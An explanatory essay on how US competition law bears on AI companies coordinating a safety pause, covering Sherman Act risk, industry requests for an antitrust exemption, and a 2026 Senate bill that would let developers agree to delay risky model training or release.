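Competition law is the clearest way the United States might deny developers a right to organise. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell a product.

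A court that did consider the justification might still reject it. In the 1970s, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that argument against the prospect of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

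Commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating help a commons to last. Felstead notes that in a pact between AI companies, they would also be evidence of an agreement, which could breach competition law. A company that pauses alone avoids this problem because it has made no agreement, but its rivals can carry on.

Companies face much less antitrust risk when they talk about safety than when they agree to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to work together on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but that statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development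 or the date of a release. According to Just Security, the two federal antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty by withdrawing older guidance in late 2024.

This distinction explains an apparent disagreement between the companies. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed none. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

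Smaller competitors object to any such exemption. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere, who argues that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere would gain if the leading companies stayed under antitrust suspicion, but his objection is sound because an agreement to slow down could also protect those companies' position.

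The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, is meant to let AI companies agree on restraint without letting them form a cartel. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, or agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. The risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. Before agreeing to a delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval.

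If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. This would be hard for companies that gain commercially when a competitor slows down. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by letting a careless foreign developer take the lead.

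The bill would keep the notices secret, which is a weakness because the public might never learn that the companies had stopped, or what danger had led them to stop. Some secrecy is reasonable when a notice describes how to make a weapon, but the bill would bar the Justice Department from publishing even a summary that revealed a notice's substance. Congress could amend it to allow a short public summary that leaves out the dangerous details.

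Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating the defence bill by early November, after a July vote to take it up failed over unrelated matters.

Even if an exemption passed, it would only permit companies to agree. It would not protect them from European competition authorities, and a developer that refused to join could continue as before. Felstead prefers a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when its model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obeyed the statute would not be conspiring, and it would also bind American developers that did not want to stop.
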